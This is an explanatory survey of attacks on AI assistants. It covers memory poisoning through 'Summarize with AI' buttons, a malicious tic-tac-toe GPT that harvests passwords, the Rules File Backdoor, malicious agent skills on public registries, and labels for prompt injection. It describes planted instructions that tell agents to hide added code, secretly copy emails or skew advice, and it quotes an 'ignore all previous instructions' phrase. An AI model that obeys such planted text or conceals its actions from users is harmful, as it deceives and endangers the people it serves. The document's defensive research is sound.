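Suppose Maria reads a post about frying pans on a cookware shop's blog and clicks the button. She gets a decent summary, and the assistant saves a note that the shop is a trusted source on kitchen equipment. Three weeks later she asks which pressure cooker to buy. The model receives the note alongside things Maria told it herself, such as the size of her kitchen. If nothing in the note shows that the shop wrote it, the model may take it for Maria's own opinion and recommend the shop's cookers.

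A single click on the button lets the shop save a note in the assistant's memory, and that note can affect any number of later answers. In an agent tested for *MemoryDojo* (2026), an instruction planted in the first session was still part of the agent's input before the twentieth session.

### What Microsoft found

In an episode of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), Noam Kochavi explains that his team at Microsoft came across this marketing tactic while searching emails for attacks like Reprompt. Many of the links they found were innocent, but one prompt stood out because it contained the word "remember". That prompt led them to the website of a legitimate-looking education service, which had a "Summarize with AI" button for each of the major assistants.

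The team widened the search to more assistants. In 60 days of email traffic, they found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance, law and food. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products.

Most of the example prompts Microsoft published ask for a summary and add a short request to remember the site as an authority on its subject. The most aggressive ones try to save whole passages of advertising, with a list of product features. One promotes a web address that people could easily confuse with a well-known site's. Microsoft also worries that an assistant that trusts a site may trust the comments strangers post there, though the company didn't test this.

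These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether any recommendation changed. It shows one assistant's list of memories with a fictional website saved as a trusted source, so the technique worked at least once. But the effect varied by assistant and over time, and Microsoft says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Its examples of serious harm, such as a business that fails after an assistant promotes cryptocurrency, are hypothetical.

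The number of companies could easily be too low, because the search covered links in emails and most people would come across these buttons on websites. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) inflates the reported number to "over 50 companies", apparently confusing companies with prompts.

### CiteMET and the marketers' defence

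Microsoft traced the trend to ready-made tools, in particular a free software package called CiteMET. The name stands for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable", and the method comes from the marketer Metehan Yesilyurt, who was getting fewer visitors from Google. Yesilyurt (2025) called it "SEO for AI memory" in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*. SEO, or search engine optimisation, means adapting a website to rank higher in search results.

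He suggested that online shops promote the buttons shortly before Black Friday, so that customers' assistants would already remember the brand when the customers asked for shopping advice. He also offered a free link generator and a plugin for WordPress, which many websites run on. *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* (Berry, 2025) describes the later CiteMET package, which creates links for all the major assistants from a page's address, a brand name and a prompt template.

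Berry argues that the buttons offer "genuine utility" because they give the reader a summary or analysis of the page. He also warns against "manipulative prompts", but his example is a prompt that tells the assistant to ignore all previous instructions, and he objects to such prompts because assistants detect them. His own template asks the assistant to remember the brand as an expert.

After Microsoft's report, Yesilyurt told a journalist that the word "remember" was never meant to be coercive (de Wet, 2026, *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*). He had been blunter about the aim in his original article, where he told marketers that the buttons "nudge users to inject your content into prompts".

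The argument that these buttons are useful gives little support to the request to remember, though it does justify the summary. Several of Yesilyurt's own example buttons, such as one that adapts a recipe to a special diet, don't mention memory and would be just as useful to the reader. The request benefits only the company, and the button's label doesn't disclose it, which may matter under consumer law on hidden promotion.

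It's also unclear how much the companies gain. Yesilyurt wrote that the method was working and showed screenshots of visits from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, but those visitors may simply have followed a link in a summary. He conceded that few people might click the buttons. The web agency WP Barista points out that a memory stays in the account of the person who clicked, so it can't make the assistant recommend the company to anyone else.

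### Tests of planted memories

Nobody seems to have published a test of the buttons themselves. Two studies from 2026 are similar, but they tested indirect injection, with the instruction placed in a document or web page that the user asked the assistant to read.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) divides the attack into three steps: the assistant must save the false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation and then act on it. The researchers tried to plant 500 false memories, such as preferences and beliefs, in each of six models. They put each memory either in a fake user review or in a text that a language model had improved through trial and error.

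| Model | Saved from a fake review | Saved from the improved text | Affected a later chat on a related topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 64.2% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% | 85% |

The last column covers only chats in which the system had retrieved the memory. The system retrieved it at least 90% of the time when the user asked about a related topic, and at most 8% of the time otherwise. When the models did receive the memory in unrelated chats, it affected at most 6% of them. This suggests that a planted recommendation has little effect until the user asks about the company's line of business, which is when the company wants it to work. Commercial messages were also among the easiest to plant.

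Pulipaka and colleagues then tested previously successful attacks on the assistants' public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22. The software around the model also affected how much was saved. GPT-5.5 saved nearly everything in a setup modelled on ChatGPT, but less in setups modelled on Claude and Gemini. This fits Microsoft's remark that the effect of the buttons varied by assistant.

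A different kind of memory can affect almost any answer. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, asked five inexpensive models to summarise a news article containing an extra line meant for any AI that read it. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always saved a note that the user preferred very short answers without warnings. Cahyono then put each model's notes into its input and asked it everyday questions about health, money and safety.

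In one example, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a petrol generator to keep it out of the rain. Without the planted note, Gemini began by warning the user never to run it indoors or in the garage, because of carbon monoxide. With the note, its whole answer was "Under an eave or awning." Across 100 such questions, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's left out something critical. When the same article didn't contain the extra line, the figures were 21% and 7%.

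Cahyono also planted a milder note in the assistants' memory, saying that the user liked short, simple answers. It had almost the same effect as a genuine user preference. Gemini left out something critical in 65% of answers after the planted note and 64% after the genuine one, while DeepSeek did so in 24% and 23%, respectively.

Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the planted preference. GPT-6 Luna occasionally noted that the user liked brevity, but never that they wanted no warnings, and its later answers didn't get worse. Cahyono had the models write notes after every conversation, which real assistants may not do. He also didn't show that the missing warnings cause harm. When another model played the user and made a plan based on each answer, the planted note didn't lead to worse plans.

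Neither study establishes how well the buttons work. The buttons' prompts are plainly worded, and plain wording in the fake reviews hardly ever worked on GPT-5.5. But a button puts the request in the user's own message, where an assistant has much more reason to obey it.

This also weakens a defence that Pulipaka and colleagues tried, which was to tell the models not to save memories when instructions in outside material prompted them to. A carefully tuned version of this warning cut the success rate of the original attacks to between 0% and 6%, though attacks adapted to it did better on some models. The models still correctly saved what the user directly asked them to save. A request from a button looks just like a direct request from the user, so this defence would probably not stop it.

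### What has changed in the assistants

Microsoft says that Copilot blocks known injection patterns and separates the user's instructions from outside content. Separation is weak against these buttons because they put the outside content in the user's own message.

ChatGPT now probably leaves the button's prompt in the input box for the visitor to send. The change came after GPT-5's release, judging by a link in *It's Dead Jim?*, an undated complaint on OpenAI's forum.

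OpenAI has also changed how ChatGPT's memory works. Its June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, explains that saved memories relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to "remember" something. Many of the buttons use that word. The new system works in the background, drawing on many conversations to build and revise a broader picture of the user.

In a forum thread called *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a user complains that ChatGPT now seems to keep only the gist of instructions they had deliberately saved. A single request planted by a company might also be reduced to its gist and become less effective, but nobody appears to have tested this.

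The new system may also make a planted memory harder to find. Users could previously read a list of saved notes, and Willison had already objected in May 2025 that ChatGPT's use of past chats took away this control. Users now get a summary, which may omit details according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, though some users can switch back to the list. To remove a saved memory completely, a user has to delete both the memory and the chat it came from, because deleting only the chat can leave the memory in place.

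### Why users may not notice

The companies write their request in ordinary words in the link's address, not in invisible characters or gibberish. If the assistant waits for the user to send the prompt, the request also appears in the input box. Microsoft advises people to hover over a link before they click. But the address is long, with plus signs or codes in place of spaces, and Berry notes that most people use AI on their phones, where they can't hover.

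A user who reads the prompt may not object to it. They wanted the summary, they chose to read the site, and a polite request to remember the site as a good source doesn't look like an attack. The effect comes weeks later, in an answer that may be reasonable except that it favours one company.

Many of the buttons prompt the assistant to treat the company as a source to cite, and citations may be the part of an answer that people are least careful about. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), a study of Copilot users, found that participants were wary of companies paying to have their links cited, but that for matters of fact they trusted the cited links regardless of the website.

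Users also have no neutral answer to compare a recommendation with. In the experiments in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), language models strongly favoured certain brands when products were otherwise identical, but this preference disappeared once the products differed in quality. A user who gets a brand recommendation therefore can't easily tell whether it reflects the product, the model's training or a planted note.

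Kochavi suggests asking the assistant why it gave an odd answer and what it remembers. ChatGPT can list the memories and past chats behind an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. Memory can also influence how ChatGPT words its web searches, so it may still affect an answer based on a fresh search.

Someone who suspects a planted memory can ask ChatGPT for the same recommendation again in a temporary chat with personalisation turned off. If the answer changes, the memory may be the reason, though ChatGPT's answers can also vary between chats when no memory is involved.

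## Custom assistants, skills and rules files written by strangers

A stranger who writes a custom assistant, or a file that the user's own assistant keeps consulting, can supply pages of instructions that apply whenever either is used, whereas a "Summarize with AI" button adds one request to one chat.

Maria might find a recipe bot that someone has configured and published. When she chats with it, the model already has the stranger's instructions, which she can't see. Or she might install a recipe skill in the agent she already uses. Her agent still has access to her accounts and files, and now also follows a stranger's instructions. Programmers do much the same when they add someone else's rules file to a project.

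| | Custom assistant | Skill | Rules file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text enters | Ahead of the user's first message in every chat | From a file the agent reads when it uses the skill | From a file in the project the assistant is working on |
| Authority | A developer's, which prevails over the user's | Probably the same as a rules file | None by default, but the user implicitly delegates some |
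| Can the user read it? | Not normally | Yes, except for hidden text and anything the skill downloads later | Yes, except for hidden text |
| What else the stranger can supply | Connections to outside services | Programs that run on the user's computer | Nothing |

The authority levels in the table follow OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, and other companies may rank these texts differently. Skills probably get at least as much authority as rules files, because a user who installs a skill is more clearly asking the assistant to follow it.

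A skill can also act on the user's computer. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a skill's programs typically run with all of the user's permissions and require little confirmation.

### A game of tic-tac-toe that asks for a password

OpenAI launched custom GPTs in November 2023, and Rehberger built a malicious one within days. Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents* describes how the GPT offers to play tic-tac-toe but first asks for personal information, supposedly to improve the game. The GPT then sends whatever the user types, including a password, to Rehberger's server as part of the web address of a hidden image.

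OpenAI checked GPTs before their makers could share them, and it rejected Rehberger's first version, which contained words such as "steal" and "malicious". He changed the wording and the GPT passed. He then saw a notice that it might appear in the GPT Store, OpenAI's public catalogue, so he restricted it to people who had the link. He thought a language model was probably doing the checking, so a dubious GPT might sometimes pass by luck.

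Rehberger reported the GPT on 13 November, and OpenAI closed the report two days later as "Not Applicable". In December OpenAI began checking image addresses, which made it harder to send data this way. But the GPT could still ask for a password, and many GPTs have legitimate ways to send data elsewhere. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found that 109 of 500 sampled GPTs relied on third-party services. Someone who gives a travel GPT their email address may well expect a booking company to receive it, so the transfer alone doesn't show that the GPT is stealing data.

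### What researchers found in the GPT Store

Two months after the launch, Antebi, Azulay and colleagues (2024) warned in *GPT in Sheep's Clothing* that people could use custom GPTs to attack those who chat with them. Surveys of the GPT Store have found plenty of rule-breaking but little evidence of such attacks.

The largest survey is by Shen and colleagues. According to Liu and colleagues, it covered 755,297 custom GPTs and found that 2,051, fewer than three in a thousand, violated OpenAI's policies, for instance by leaking private data or producing harmful content. Not all of them would harm their own users, because a GPT that writes forbidden content may be doing what its users want.

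*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) examined 1,000 GPTs, prioritising those that could analyse data, run code or handle files. Some broke OpenAI's rules, but none sent users to a malicious website, so the researchers built their own example, which directed people to online gambling.

*Opening A Pandora's Box* (2024) shows a few public GPTs with questionable instructions. One inserted targeted advertising, and another, an image generator, had instructions meant to get around OpenAI's ethical rules.

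Researchers can often read a GPT's supposedly hidden instructions. In *A First Look at GPT Apps*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied three GPT stores over ten months and collected the configurations of the 10,000 most popular GPTs. They could easily extract nearly 90% of the instructions. This offers users little protection, since they would need to suspect a GPT before trying to extract its instructions. Users also can't learn from the instructions what an outside service does with the data it receives.

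A survey can also miss GPTs that are removed before it examines them. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) started with 16,717 GPTs from a list compiled by March 2024, but 1,813 were no longer accessible. Their makers or OpenAI may have removed them for various reasons.

### How much people tell a chatbot that wants their data

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, ran a randomised experiment on 502 people to find out how much a malicious chatbot could get them to reveal. They built 12 chatbots by combining three open-weight models with four sets of hidden instructions:

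- The benign chatbot had ordinary instructions to chat with the user.
- The direct chatbot was to ask for personal information at every turn.
- The user-benefit chatbot was to help with the user's request first and then ask.
- The reciprocal chatbot was to help and ask too, but also to show empathy, tell short stories about other people's experiences and promise confidentiality.

The models refused a plain instruction to collect personal information, but complied once the researchers gave them a role in which asking for it would be part of the job.

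The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and randomly assigned each person to one chatbot. They excluded 98 of the 600 people who finished, for failing attention checks, hardly using the chatbot or answering the questionnaire carelessly. That left 40 to 45 people per chatbot. Participants could talk about anything. They thought the study was about their experience with the chatbot and learned its full purpose only at the end, when they could withdraw their data.

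A language model then counted the personal details in each conversation, using a list of 103 categories. One of the researchers checked 60 conversations by hand and mostly agreed with the model's results.

| Instructions | Personal details revealed | Perceived privacy risk | People caught giving false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Hardly any | Low | 3 |
| Direct | Most | High | 16 |
| User-benefit | About as many as direct | High | 17 |
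| Reciprocal | More than benign, fewer than direct | Lowest of the three malicious chatbots | 4 |

The last column comes from a check of 140 participants, half of whom admitted giving false information. Where possible, Zhan and colleagues compared what these people had told the chatbot with their Prolific profiles. They confirmed 40 cases of false details, nearly all from people who had used the direct or user-benefit chatbot.

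Zhan and colleagues consider the reciprocal chatbot the most effective, although it collected less information than the other two malicious ones. Users trusted it about as much as the benign chatbot and were no more likely to say they had lied to it. Participants expressed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with the direct chatbot, and one said it felt like an interrogation. Nobody described the reciprocal chatbot as uncomfortable, though a few people found its stories artificial. An attacker might therefore prefer blunt questions to collect as much information as possible, or sympathy to get true details without arousing suspicion.

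The malicious chatbots collected more personal data than the benign one, which is unsurprising because the benign one rarely asked for any. A web form is a more informative comparison. In a separate test, people saw a form before the chat inviting them to share personal data for a more personalised experience. Only 24% disclosed anything, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot.

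Participants most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, which are less valuable to a criminal than a password. Some mentioned their health or income. Participants knew they were in a study, which may have made them more trusting than they would be with a stranger's chatbot.

The chatbots ran on Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3, which are now old models. The largest model extracted the most, while Mistral often stopped asking after a few turns. More capable models might therefore extract more, if they comply. The researchers also tried their instructions on GPT-4o with made-up messages and got similar responses, but they didn't publish a GPT in OpenAI's store.

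### The Rules File Backdoor

The files that guide a coding assistant are an attractive target because the assistant already has access to the user's project and can change it, whereas a malicious chatbot has to get most of its information from the conversation.

Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, describes an attack that his company, Pillar Security, named the Rules File Backdoor. Rules files typically contain coding standards and advice on how a project is organised. Programmers share them on forums and dedicated websites, and templates for new projects often include them.

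The researchers wrote a rules file that looked like harmless advice on writing web pages but also contained instructions hidden in invisible characters, like those in the previous attacks. When they asked Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, for a simple web page, it wrote the page but added a line that loads a script from the attacker's website.

The hidden text presented this script as a security requirement and instructed the assistant not to mention it. Cursor did not mention the extra line in its reply to the programmer. According to SC Media, GitHub Copilot also added the script without mentioning it.

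The attack may harm other people more than the programmer. Once the page is online, the attacker's script runs in every visitor's browser. The rules file also stays in the project, where it affects the whole team's work, and people who copy the project usually copy the file too.

The line is visible in the finished page, so a programmer who reviews the code can still catch it. This is easy enough in a short web page but harder in a large program. Karliner points out that a rules file could also lead an assistant to use weak encryption or leave out a security check, which would be harder to notice than a link to a strange website.

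GitHub and the makers of Cursor initially replied that users were responsible for reviewing such material. But on 1 May 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text, which makes Pillar's version of the attack easier to notice there. The warning doesn't help when someone copies a file from another site, or when the harmful advice is in plain view. Karliner describes a demonstration and reports no real victims.

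### Malicious skills on public registries

Criminals have already used skills on a large scale. Anthropic added skills to Claude Code in October 2025, and three months later two public registries listed more than 98,000 of them. A skill's instructions are in a text file called SKILL.md.

Another registry, ClawHub, hosts skills for OpenClaw, an agent that people connect to their email, WhatsApp and calendars. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) dates the first documented campaign of malicious skills to February 2026, when the group OpenSourceMalware reported more than 30.

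Researchers soon reported much larger counts. Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi, with help from his own OpenClaw agent, examined every skill on ClawHub. Liu and colleagues searched the registries skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which list skills from public projects on GitHub. *MalSkills* (2026) reports a search of seven registries with a new detection program. The program flagged 620 skills, and two of the researchers confirmed that 400 of them were malicious.

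| Search | Where and when | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koi | ClawHub, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Koi, update | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 | Under 8% |
| *MalSkills* | Seven registries, published March 2026 | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.3% |

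The share on ClawHub is so high mainly because one campaign accounted for 335 of the first 341 malicious skills. The other registries also had a dominant attacker, with a single publisher behind 85 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious. These counts therefore reflect how many skills one attacker can publish more than how many attackers there are.

Liu and colleagues also used a strict test for calling a skill malicious. They searched for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 skills, and ran each one in an isolated environment with fake passwords for it to steal. In these runs, 762 skills did something suspicious, and the team counted a skill as malicious only if two researchers independently agreed. Each run lasted at most a minute, so a skill designed to wait longer would have seemed harmless. In a sample of 413 rejected candidates, 93% had triggers that hadn't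 gone off, so the team regards its count of 157 malicious skills as a minimum.

Other published figures count risky skills as well as malicious ones. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports a critical security issue in 534 skills, 13.4% of those it examined, but such an issue may be a careless mistake. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads. Snyk and Koi sell security products, which gives them a reason to publicise alarming numbers, although the academic searches confirm that malicious skills exist.

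It's much less clear how many people these skills have harmed. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) describes a family of skills that the security company Zenity Labs investigated, with 1.7 million downloads. The attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal login details. Some downloads may have come before that change, and one person can download a skill several times, so the number of victims could be far lower.

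### Skills that deliver malicious code

The large campaign on ClawHub, which Koi called ClawHavoc, used skills advertised as tools for popular tasks such as tracking cryptocurrency wallets or summarising YouTube videos. Their instructions looked professional but listed a "prerequisite" that the user had to install first.

On Windows, this was a program in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't scan. On a Mac, the user had to copy a command from a web page and run it. Koi traced the Mac version to Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and files.

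This is the ClickFix trick delivered through a skill. But the user doesn't always have to run the command. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes later skills whose instructions directed the agent to a page with a similar command. An agent that can run commands may then run it and infect the computer.

Other skills contain the harmful code from the start. Two that Koi found did search a betting website, but each time someone ran a search, a line buried in the program also gave the attacker control of the computer. Another was presented as a weather tool but sent the file containing OpenClaw's login details to an outside address.

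The publisher of the 85 skills in Liu and colleagues' data impersonated a different brand with each one. Every skill assured users that their login details would never be transmitted, but installed code from the attacker's server. Another attacker copied a genuine skill for making presentations and added three lines that made the agent run a "backup" program, which secretly uploaded the user's files.

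That example shows why malicious code can be hard to separate from malicious instructions. The program stole the files, but the agent ran it only because of a line of ordinary text. Liu and colleagues found 632 security problems in the 157 skills, 84% of them in SKILL.md. Only about a third of the problems were attempts to manipulate the agent or leak data through its instructions, so much of the harmful text must have served another purpose, such as getting malicious code onto the computer.

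*MalSkillBench* (2026) classified 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that most were familiar attacks on shared software, adapted to skills. As in the other searches, a few large campaigns dominated.

### Skills whose harm lies in the instructions

A smaller group of skills can do harm without any malicious program. Liu and colleagues found 16 that tried to override the agent's instructions without downloading code, and eight others that tried to override them and also downloaded code.

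One of the skills, which handles email, instructs the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient whenever a message has several recipients, without asking or telling the user. An agent that obeys uses its normal ability to send email, so antivirus software has nothing to detect. Another skill connects to the messaging service Slack and includes an instruction not to use the agent's tool for asking the user questions. A third, called AI Truthfulness Enforcer, is presented as a safety feature but is designed to override the agent's other instructions.

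Unit 42 found two such skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026. The publisher of one, money-radar, described it as a source of advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and use the links in it, which earned the publisher a commission.

The publisher of money-radar had much more control than the businesses with "Summarize with AI" buttons, which also wanted assistants to recommend them. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time by editing the list, without touching the skill. The user would see what looked like a considered recommendation from their own agent.

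The other skill, letssendit, recruited agents into a scheme involving a new cryptocurrency. Each agent paid into the publisher's wallet, and once enough had joined, the publisher would buy the currency at the lowest price before giving any to the agents. Outsiders might then mistake the agents' activity for real demand and push up the price, letting the publisher sell at a profit. Unit 42 doesn't report how much money anyone lost.

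Some skills keep affecting the agent after the user has finished with them. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) warns of skills that "quietly reprogram what an agent will do next time it wakes up". *MalSkillBench* describes two that rewrite the agent's description of its identity and goals. Another makes every later session download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never uses the skill again.

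Skills that skew an agent's advice may be more common than the counts suggest. To confirm that a skill was malicious, Liu and colleagues mainly looked for password theft, unexpected connections, disguised code and attempts to gain extra permissions. A skill that only skews advice might show none of these signs. It is also harder to judge, because recommending one's own products isn't always malicious.

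### Registry checks and their results

After the February campaigns, ClawHub began sending every skill to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. OpenClaw describes how the check works.

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files together and computes a fingerprint of the package. If VirusTotal has already analysed an identical package, ClawHub uses that result.
2. Otherwise, one of Google's Gemini models reads the whole skill, starting with SKILL.md. It looks for downloads of outside code, access to private data and instructions that could push the agent into unsafe behaviour.
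3. ClawHub approves the skill if the result is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious, and blocks downloads if it is malicious.
4. VirusTotal scans every available skill again each day, in case it has changed.

OpenClaw admits that this is "not a silver bullet", since a malicious request in ordinary language won't match any known virus. ClawHub also uses a scanner called ClawScan, and in June 2026 it added one from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

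Unit 42 made its findings while VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main checks. Besides money-radar and letssendit, it found three skills that delivered malware and were still available. Two of them used almost the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, and ClawHub had given one of these a "Pass". The third had 22 MB of meaningless characters after the malicious command, because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had exposed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

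Other registries have similar gaps. Of the 400 malicious skills in *MalSkills*, 262 were in three registries that claimed to have security checks. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the security company AIR got a harmless test skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents.

These cases show that malicious skills can get through, but not how often. Estimating the rate would also require knowing how many the registries block, and none of them seems to publish this in a form outsiders can check.

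Scanners can also disagree about the same skill. On 16 February 2026, two companies assessed a skill on the registry skills.sh that helps agents use VirusTotal. The registry's page for the skill, *virustotal-automation* (2026), shows a "Pass" from Socket and a "Fail" from Gen. Gen objected that the skill had the agent follow plans from an outside server, which an attacker might take over. This was a risk rather than evidence that the skill's author meant any harm. A user who sees both results has little basis for choosing between them.

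Stricter scanning would block many useful skills, because some legitimate tools, such as those that test security or manage passwords, need to do many of the things that malware does. When Liu and colleagues flagged skills based only on suspicious patterns in the files, at most about 1% of the flagged skills were malicious.

Attackers can also change what a skill does after it has passed review. A daily scan may catch new code in the skill itself, but money-radar's publisher only had to edit a list on a website. Some attackers also target the reviewers. In October 2026, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* reported on this tactic after an analysis of 35,878 skills.

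Registries removed, or at least stopped listing, all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported. This prevents new installations but may not help people who already have the skills. Unit 42 notes that some early ClawHub skills set up a scheduled task on the computer that kept the attacker connected after the user removed the skill.

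## Direct injection, indirect injection or social engineering: testing the labels on the cases

Suppose Maria pastes a recipe into her assistant without noticing that the site's owner has added an instruction to it. Security researchers could call this direct injection, indirect injection or social engineering, depending on whose definitions they use. The label affects which defences a company builds, how it tests them and how it responds when someone reports a problem.

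### Two meanings of "direct"

Some writers call an injection direct when it arrives in the user's message, whoever wrote it. Others call it direct when the attacker is the person using the assistant. The two definitions agree when attackers type their own prompts, but they conflict in Maria's case, because the stranger's instruction is in her message and she isn't the attacker.

The confusion goes back to the origin of the term "indirect injection". Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Not what you've signed up for* to describe prompts that an attacker plants in material an assistant is likely to retrieve. But their list of ways to deliver such prompts also includes "user-driven injections", in which the assistant retrieves nothing. They give two examples. In the first, which resembles Samoilenko's attack, the user pastes altered text. In the second, the attacker persuades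 people to try a prompt written in a different language. They call the second "classic" social engineering, so the same passage treats it both as a way to deliver indirect injection and as social engineering.

The nonprofit OWASP (2026) publishes a list of the main security risks in applications built on language models. In 2023, as SC Media recounts, OWASP linked prompt injection closely to jailbreaks. The 2025 edition distinguished direct from indirect injection more clearly. It counted an injection as direct if the user's prompt changes the model's behaviour in an unintended way, whether or not the user means it to. By that definition, Maria accidentally carried out a direct injection.

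SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions [2026]* gives an example of unintentional injection. A company hides instructions in a job description to detect applicants who use AI. An applicant who uses a chatbot to improve their CV triggers the instructions and never learns why the company flagged the application. Only the applicant's part is unintentional, since the company hid the instructions on purpose, as a teacher does with the homework tool from George Washington University.

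The latest edition of OWASP's LLM Top 10 came out in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, its prompt injection entry covers input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* adds that nobody has to type the input or be able to see it, and mentions tag characters.

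This covers most user-delivered attacks, but not malicious custom assistants. Rehberger built a tic-tac-toe GPT and configured it to ask for passwords, so it acted against the user's intentions but as its developer intended.

NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes direct from indirect attacks first by who the attacker is. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a direct attack as one in which the attacker is "the primary user of the system". A jailbreak is one kind of direct attack. In an indirect injection, a third party controls something the model will read, such as a document or web page, and the glossary specifies that the attack works through this material "rather than through user-provided input".

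Maria's recipe fits neither definition fully. A third party is behind the attack, as in indirect injection, but the text arrives as user-provided input, as in direct injection. However, another passage in the taxonomy describes indirect injection as depending on outside material that enters the model's input "even if not provided directly by the primary system user". The words "even if" suggest that material the user does provide can count too. Vassilev and colleagues may not have had pasted text in mind.

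Several shorter definitions also require the attacker to be the user. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre and Varonis both describe direct injection as an attacker typing malicious instructions. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), a study of attacks on Google's Gemini, gives the simplest test. In direct injection "the user is the attacker", and in indirect injection "the user is the victim".

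Varonis's own CoSnitch attack shows why it is awkward to classify an injection by whether the user typed the prompt. When a user clicked the CoSnitch link, Copilot treated the attacker's prompt as if the user had typed it, though nobody had typed anything into Copilot. Varonis used the term "indirect prompt injection" only for the separate flaw involving summaries of web pages. It described the link as "automatic prompt execution", which leaves open whether the injection was direct or indirect.

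MITRE, the organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, has a separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. It divides prompt injection into three types:

- MITRE's *Direct* covers an adversary who injects prompts "directly as a user of the LLM".
- MITRE's *Indirect* covers prompts that arrive through a separate data channel, such as a website or database, and may target an unwitting user.
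- MITRE's *Triggered* covers injections set off by a user's action or an event in the victim's environment.

"Triggered" may be the closest match for Maria's recipe, because she isn't an adversary and her message isn't a separate data channel. The label fits some other attacks better. A malicious skill can sit on a computer until the user asks for something that activates it, whereas Maria's paste both delivers the instruction and sets it off.

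### The cases compared

The table compares the six cases by who wrote the instructions, whether the user could read them, what the user did, what the assistant could then do and who was harmed. Custom assistants, skills and rules files have separate rows because they differ on these points.

| Case | Author | Could the user read it? | User's action | What the assistant could do | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
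| Copied text with added instructions | A researcher | Yes, after pasting | Copied and pasted | Leak the chat through a picture's address | None |
| Invisible Unicode characters | Researchers | No | Copied and pasted | Carry out small hidden requests | None |
| Unreadable prompts | Researchers, with a search program | They could see it but not understand it | Pasted a prompt to try it | Pick out personal details and leak them | None |
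| Links that fill in a prompt | Researchers | Often not before it ran | Clicked | Search mail, files and past chats, and leak them | None |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | Businesses | Yes, if they checked | Clicked | Save a note that affects later answers | Nobody has measured it |
| Custom assistants | A researcher, in the tic-tac-toe example | Not normally | Opened it and chatted | Ask for a password and leak it | None from the example |
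| Skills | Criminals and other strangers | Mostly | Installed it | Run programs, read files, send email | Probably to people who installed them, but the number is unclear |
| Rules files | Researchers | Not the hidden part | Added it to a project | Put hostile code into the project | None |

The best evidence of real use is for the buttons and the skills, which mostly used plain-language instructions. The researchers' demonstrations more often hid the text. This may mean that attackers don't need to hide it, although readable instructions are also easier for investigators to find.

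There are four simple rules for sorting these attacks:

- **By channel:** the attack is direct if the instructions arrive in the user's message, and indirect if the assistant reads them somewhere else.
- **By author:** it is direct if the user wrote the instructions, and indirect if a third party did.
- **By knowledge:** it is direct if the user knew what the instructions would do, and indirect if not.
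- **By harm:** it is direct if the attack would harm someone other than the user, and indirect if it would harm the user.

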